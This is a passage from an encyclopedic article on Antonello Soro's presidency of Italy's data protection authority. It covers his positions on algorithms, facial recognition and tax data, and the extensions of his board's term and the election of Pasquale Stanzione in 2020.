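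This is close to what article 22 of the GDPR already provided, and it has the same gaps. The article covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a case can fall outside it if a doctor or official signs off whatever the program suggests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap by holding that a credit score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Transparency is also a weak tool against the bias Soro described. A patient may get an honest explanation of one prediction and still not know that the program makes more mistakes about women, because that only shows up when someone compares results across many patients. The GDPR also doesn't cover military operations, so none of this applies to weapons, a danger Soro named without proposing anything specific to deal with it.

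He had a stronger basis for his views on reputation scores, because the board had dealt with them. He said companies kept trying to sell ratings of people's trustworthiness. He argued that an algorithm was unfit to make such a complex judgement, and that errors and false attributions could harm the person rated. His deeper objection was to reducing a life story to a ranking, which he described, in a phrase from the economist Federico Caffè, as putting numbers in place of people. The board had blocked one such service, Mevaluate, in November 2016. A lower court partly overturned that decision, but Italy's highest court sided with the Garante in 2021, ruling that consent to a rating is invalid if people can't know how the algorithm works.

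Soro also recalled a case that involved no algorithm, in which a cooperative had posted assessments of its workers, in the form of emoticons, on the company noticeboard. The board declared this unlawful too.

Soro wrote about these subjects in three books he published as president: *Liberi e connessi* ("Free and connected", 2016), *Persone in rete* ("People online", 2018) and *Democrazia e potere dei dati* ("Democracy and the power of data", 2019). The subtitle of the last book mentions algorithms and "digital humanism", which he mentioned again in his speech of 23 June 2020. The Garante's January 2018 conference was titled *Uomini e macchine* ("Men and machines").

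### Facial recognition

That second speech, published as *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia* (2020), contains Soro's most specific position on an AI technology. He did not want to ban facial recognition permanently. He thought that in some settings, with limits and safeguards, it could do things that would otherwise be hard to achieve, but that in others it would restrict people's rights far more than the benefit justified.

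Soro worried most about people using facial recognition for ordinary things just because it is quicker. He thought they might stop noticing how intrusive the technology is and end up accepting each further loss of freedom, which he called the "slippery slope". Consent did not reassure him, because people often don't know that such systems can also be used to locate and profile them. The Garante was already dealing with everyday uses of facial recognition. Its report for 2019 has an entry on its use on passengers at Rome's Fiumicino airport and Milan's Linate. Soro's fear is reasonable, but he presented it only as a risk and gave no evidence that people who accept facial recognition at airports go on to accept general surveillance.

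Soro said the Garante had welcomed a European proposal for a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission had floated in early 2020 and then dropped. If the police were to use the technology, he wanted a national law that set the same limits everywhere, because some local councils had begun to act on their own. The Garante's board had ruled against one of them, Como, that February.

The law has since moved somewhat closer to Soro's position. In December 2021, Italy suspended most use of facial recognition cameras in public places. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public, except in cases such as searches for missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

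### Data collection and platforms

Many of Soro's strongest warnings had little to do with AI. In 2019 he described China's "life by points" as a possible new digital totalitarianism, in which the state watches people's behaviour and can shut them out of certain schools and services. His description made the Chinese system sound more unified than it was, since it consisted mostly of blacklists and local experiments. He feared a government with access to everything that companies collect.

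Soro objected to an Italian rule requiring everyone's telephone and internet traffic records to be kept for six years. The records show who contacted whom and when, and investigators use them in serious cases. He called the rule a "short-sighted challenge" to proportionality, and in 2020 pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down a directive that allowed such records to be kept for at most two years. A 2021 decree required prosecutors to get a judge's permission to see the records but did not change the six-year period.

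Soro was still concerned about wiretaps, the subject of his old bill. He told Parliament in 2019 that the Garante had been pressing prosecutors' offices since 2013 to secure their recordings, and that after a slow start nearly all had complied. He also complained about what he called "transcription journalism" in the newspapers. Razzante found the speech balanced and thought its warning about wiretaps was among its strongest. Since 2024 the law has forbidden newspapers to publish an intercept unless a judge has quoted it in a decision or the parties have used it at trial.

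Soro complained that a few platform companies decided what people see. In 2019 he said their ranking systems favoured hostile content because it held groups together, and that users ended up in closed bubbles. In 2020 he argued that search engines should give accuracy more weight than clicks, so that news of an acquittal would not appear below older links about the charges. He wanted platforms to take more responsibility but public authorities to make the final decisions on fundamental rights. He also suggested labels for unreliable content and wondered whether online anonymity should be reversible, though he admitted that this would be useless without international agreement.

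He was equally sceptical of a "data dividend", which would pay users a share of the profits from their data, because it would still treat a fundamental right as something to sell. He feared a new digital underclass of people who give up their freedom for services that only look free.

During the pandemic, Soro asked for a contact tracing app that would "trace contacts, not people", a demand about how much data the state should collect. Separately, he spoke favourably of AI in epidemiology and of algorithms as an aid to diagnosis.

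### Did privacy protect tax evaders?

The most serious criticism of the Garante in these years was that it hindered the fight against tax evasion, a large and chronic problem in Italy. In November 2018 the board warned the tax agency that its plans for compulsory electronic invoices broke the GDPR. An invoice can show what medical treatment someone had or which lawyer they hired, and the agency meant to store such details on a huge scale. Soro called this disproportionate, though he accepted the aim. A year later the dispute was about software that would use financial data to pick out likely evaders, and a budget law that limited people's rights over that data.

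Soro answered the critics in June 2020. He said the Garante had always supported measures against tax evasion and that calling it an obstacle was a distortion. He said each of its decisions had tried to keep the tax agency's data secure and accurate, which made the checks more effective. He wanted the agency to leave out irrelevant data, correct errors in the algorithm and keep humans involved. He also wanted people to be able to correct wrong information, so that the system did not label honest taxpayers as evaders.

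Soro's reply is convincing on accuracy, because false leads waste inspectors' time. It is less convincing on the amount of data, because some of what the Garante wanted to exclude might have exposed real evasion. Soro himself spoke of mediating between interests, which means that each side gives something up. Neither he nor the critics he was answering estimated how much would be lost. Parliament was not persuaded about invoices, and in late 2019 it let the agency keep the complete files for eight years.

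The Garante's influence on such laws has since shrunk. In 2019 Soro praised its compulsory opinion on draft legislation, which he said had improved the rules on the new minimum income benefit. A 2021 decree limits that opinion to texts that specify how personal data will be handled, or that authorise private bodies to handle it without leaving the details to later rules. If the government claims urgency, the Garante can give its opinion after the bill has reached Parliament.

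The tax dispute is also better evidence of Soro's independence than the Rousseau case, because he was arguing largely with his own former party, the PD. A PD-led government had made electronic invoices compulsory, and the party was back in government when the 2020 budget law passed.

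## Why did Soro's seven-year term last eight years, and how was Pasquale Stanzione chosen?

The board's term ended on 19 June 2019, but Soro stayed in office until a new board first met on 29 July 2020. Parliament kept postponing the vote, largely because the parties could not agree on candidates, and successive temporary measures kept the old board in place.

On 7 May 2019, Soro said the board was presenting its annual report "in conclusion of our mandate" (Soro, 2019, *Relazione annuale 2018*), but he presented another report thirteen months later.

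### How the old board stayed in office

Board members serve a single seven-year term. Senato della Repubblica's *Misure urgenti per assicurare la continuità delle funzioni del Collegio del Garante* (2019), a research note for senators, summarises a 2010 opinion on what should happen if Parliament is late in replacing them. The opinion came from the Council of State, which advises the government on legal questions. The Council concluded that an expired board could carry on for sixty days, a limit it took from a 2004 law on the energy sector, and that this period could not be renewed.

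That covered Soro's board until 17 August 2019, after which only legislation could keep it in office. On 6 August the cabinet approved a decree-law to avoid an interruption in the Garante's work, according to the preamble in the Camera dei deputati's *Conversione in legge, con modificazioni, del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75* (2019). A decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into an ordinary law within sixty days.

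| Legal basis | Board could stay until | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Council of State opinion 5388 of 2010 | 17 August 2019 | Probably ordinary and urgent business only, the usual rule for expired bodies |
| Decree-law 75 of 7 August 2019 | 7 October 2019 | Ordinary and urgent business only |
| Law 107 of 4 October 2019 | 31 December 2019 | Ordinary and urgent business only |
| Decree-law 162 of 30 December 2019 | 31 March 2020 | Ordinary and urgent business only |
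| Decree-law 18 of 17 March 2020 | 60 days after the end of the Covid emergency | Full powers by June 2020 |

Few people in the Senate seem to have expected the October deadline to be met. Senato della Repubblica's *Conversione in legge del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75* (2019) shows that three senators proposed a hundred days instead of sixty. The committee unanimously agreed on a deadline at the end of the year.

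The board always had legal cover, but extensions sometimes came just before the deadline. *Legge 4 ottobre 2019, n. 107* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2019) took effect on 6 October, a day before the old deadline. The next extension, one paragraph in a long list of postponed deadlines in *Decreto-legge 30 dicembre 2019, n. 162* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2019), was published on 31 December, the day the previous extension expired.

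The March 2020 decree, the government's first large pandemic package, dropped the fixed date. The state of emergency was then due to end on 31 July, so the board could have stayed until late September. In June Soro said the legislature had "only recently" lifted the rule limiting the board to ordinary business. That change most likely came from the March decree or the law that converted it in April.

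### Were the big fines valid?

The board fined Eni Gas e Luce in December 2019 and TIM in January 2020, while the law still limited it to ordinary and urgent business. No court appears to have annulled a decision from this period for exceeding that limit, and it is unclear whether either company or anyone else made that argument.

A company could have argued that a fine of almost 28 million euros was not ordinary business. That would have been a better argument than claiming the board had no right to sit at all, since its term had been extended without a break. Vincenzo Vita, the former PD senator who had wanted a proper discussion of the candidates in 2012, thought the phrase "ordinary business" made little sense for such bodies. Vita (2019) asked in *Privacy e Comunicazioni, Garanti in agonia* whether the broadcasting regulator, Agcom, could still punish channels for breaking the rules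 on equal airtime. He thought it would be bizarre if it could not, since protecting pluralism was one of its essential tasks.

The same reasoning applies to the fines, because deciding complaints and punishing violations is routine work for a data protection authority, and the size of a fine depends mostly on the company and the violation. The limit would have mattered more for new general rules or a reorganisation of the staff. The thirty-day deadline for going to court passed long ago, so nobody could start such a case now.

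The extensions weakened the board's security of tenure more than the validity of its decisions. The government was renewing the board's mandate a few months at a time while the board was criticising the government's plans for tax data. The government could not dismiss a member, but it could have let the mandate expire. That was a weak threat, because Italy would then have had no working authority to enforce the GDPR. Even so, a regulator should not depend on a government it supervises for its next extension.

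### Why Parliament did not vote

In his last annual speech, on 23 June 2020, Soro blamed the deadlock on the government crisis and then the health emergency. He said the extension had caused some difficulties, mainly because its length was uncertain, Parliament postponed the vote for short periods at a time, and the law had limited the board to ordinary business. He added that the board had nevertheless worked with full commitment.

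The dates support only part of this explanation. Parliament published its call for candidates on 19 April 2019, sixty-one days before the term ended, which left almost no margin because the law requires at least sixty days between the call and the appointment. The term expired seven weeks before the crisis began on 8 August, when the Lega's leader, Matteo Salvini, announced that he was abandoning the coalition with the Five Star Movement. The cabinet had approved the first extension two days earlier.

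The government crisis explains the delay in late summer. The prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, resigned on 20 August, and Five Star opened talks with the PD, its old opponent. *Cronache costituzionali italiane, settembre-dicembre 2019* (2019) describes hurried negotiations over a shared programme, in which the deputy premiership was the hardest point. Conte's second government took office in early September. Any understanding the Lega and Five Star might have had about the Garante no longer mattered, because the Lega was now in opposition and Five Star was governing with Soro's party.

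But that government had been in office for more than five months when the planned handover of 18 February 2020 fell through, and Italy found its first local outbreak of Covid a few days later. Neither of Soro's reasons explains the delay during those months. FIRSTonline's *Nomine Garante privacy e Agcom, La Russa non passa* described a deadlock between the parties, especially over the Garante. Agcom's term had also expired, in July 2019, and the parties were negotiating over both bodies together.

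### A contest decided by age

Much of the bargaining concerned Ignazio La Russa, a lawyer, former defence minister and co-founder of Fratelli d'Italia, the right-wing party led by Giorgia Meloni. The centre-right held a little over 40% of the seats in each chamber, enough under the limited vote to elect one of the two board members each chamber chose, whatever the government parties did. The board would probably be split two against two, and its members would then have to choose a president.

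If candidates for president tied, the oldest would get the job, Manancourt explained. The president's casting vote would then let their side win later ties too. A party could therefore improve its chances of controlling the board by nominating someone old. According to FIRSTonline, La Russa was the oldest candidate in December 2019 and would get at least the vice-presidency if the centre-right stayed united and there was no agreement on a president.

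The majority tried to change how the president was chosen. Senato della Repubblica's *Emendamento al disegno di legge di bilancio* (2019) would have added a fifth member to serve as president. The prime minister would propose a name, and two-thirds of the members of the relevant parliamentary committees would have to approve it. Until the president was appointed, the elected member with the highest share of the vote would stand in, and age would only break ties.

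The amendment's stated aims were to bring Italy into line with the GDPR and make the authority more independent. The first aim is unconvincing because the GDPR expressly allows parliaments to appoint regulators. The second is doubtful because the amendment would have given the government a say it did not have. The two-thirds rule was a safeguard, though, and would probably have forced the majority to choose a candidate whom some of the opposition could accept. The Senate's budget committee ruled the amendment inadmissible on 10 December, and the chambers then postponed the vote planned for 19 December.

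By February, Manancourt was reporting two front-runners: La Russa, born in 1947, and Pasquale Stanzione, a retired law professor born in 1945. Because Stanzione was older, La Russa could still win a seat but could no longer become president on a tie. The majority had wanted this result from the amendment, whether or not anyone chose Stanzione for his age.

### Stricter rules, same parties

Parliament was also using new appointment rules. The government had rewritten article 153 of the Privacy Code in 2018 while adapting Italian law to the GDPR. According to the Senato della Repubblica note, candidates now had to apply at least thirty days before the appointment, in response to a public call on the websites of both chambers and the Garante, and their CVs had to appear online.

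The expertise requirement also changed, from recognised competence in law or computing in 2012 to proven experience in data protection, "with particular reference" to law or computing. The new wording is stricter about the field and would have excluded Soro in 2012 much more clearly than the old text did, but it no longer guarantees that someone on the board will understand computers.

The campaigners of 2012 had therefore won part of what they wanted. There were still no committee hearings, and members of Parliament did not have to compare the applicants. Shortly before the vote, in Blitz Quotidiano's *Autorità, Privacy e Comunicazioni*, Vita asked the parties to publish their shortlists and let committees question the candidates. He called the usual division of seats between parties a nightmare. After the vote, Vita (2020), in *Privacy e Comunicazioni, i due Garanti chiudono un mandato*,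 complained that members had filled in their ballots with names sent round by the group leaders. He was writing mainly about Agcom, but the results for the Garante fit his description.

### The vote of July 2020

Parliament finally voted on 14 July 2020. The Senate elected Stanzione and Agostino Ghiglia, and the Chamber elected Ginevra Cerrina Feroni and Guido Scorza. IAPP's *Italian Parliament appoints Garante board members* lists the names but not the vote totals, which would have to come from the two chambers' records.

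The PD backed Stanzione, Five Star backed Scorza, the Lega backed Cerrina Feroni, and Fratelli d'Italia backed Ghiglia, one of its own politicians and a former deputy. The government parties and the opposition therefore took two seats each, as the PD and the centre-right had in 2012. The public call had changed who could apply, but there is little sign that it took the choice away from party leaders.

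Politicians still spoke of the board in those terms five years later. When opposition parties demanded in November 2025 that the whole board go, Meloni, by then prime minister, replied that the PD and Five Star had put its leadership in place. "Perhaps they could have chosen better," she said, according to QdNapoli's *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy* (2025). She was open to discussing a new law on appointments.

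The new board met on 29 July 2020 and unanimously elected Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice-president, Blitz Quotidiano reported. As in 2012, the presidency went to the PD's choice and the vice-presidency to the centre-right's. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of how much support Stanzione had, because he was by far the oldest of the four members and would have won a tie. IAPP had reported beforehand that he was likely to get the job on seniority.

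### A professor after a politician

Stanzione had the legal background that Soro lacked. He graduated in law with honours from the University of Naples in 1968 and held a chair in private law at the University of Salerno from 1980 to 2015. Blitz Quotidiano lists among his publications a 2004 book on Italy's new privacy rules and a 2006 one on children and fundamental rights. He would easily have met the 2012 requirement. Whether he met the 2018 wording is less clear, because most of his career was in private law generally, but the book on privacy gives him a reasonable claim.

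Soro had spent those decades as a doctor, mayor, deputy and group leader. By 2020 he had eight years' experience in data protection, more than most applicants, but the ban on second terms made him ineligible.

The lawyer Rocco Panetta, who had worked at the Garante in its early years, praised Soro's board for managing the move to the GDPR and for strong enforcement, especially against telemarketing (Panetta, 2020, *Notes from the IAPP Europe, 7 Aug. 2020*). He also hoped the new board would "once again" gain wider visibility in Italy and abroad, which suggests he thought the Garante had lost some.

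### After the handover

Soro's public activity since July 2020 is poorly documented, and there is no firm evidence that he has held another public office. For the first two years, the law barred him from handling cases before the Garante or bringing complaints to it on others' behalf, which ruled out the most obvious private work for a former president. In his first annual speech, in 2021, Stanzione said the previous board had expressly handed on the task of making data protection effective for everyone.

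Stanzione was still president on 2 July 2026, when he asked Parliament to urgently fill the seat Scorza had resigned from almost six months earlier, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. The board's seven-year term ends in July 2027.
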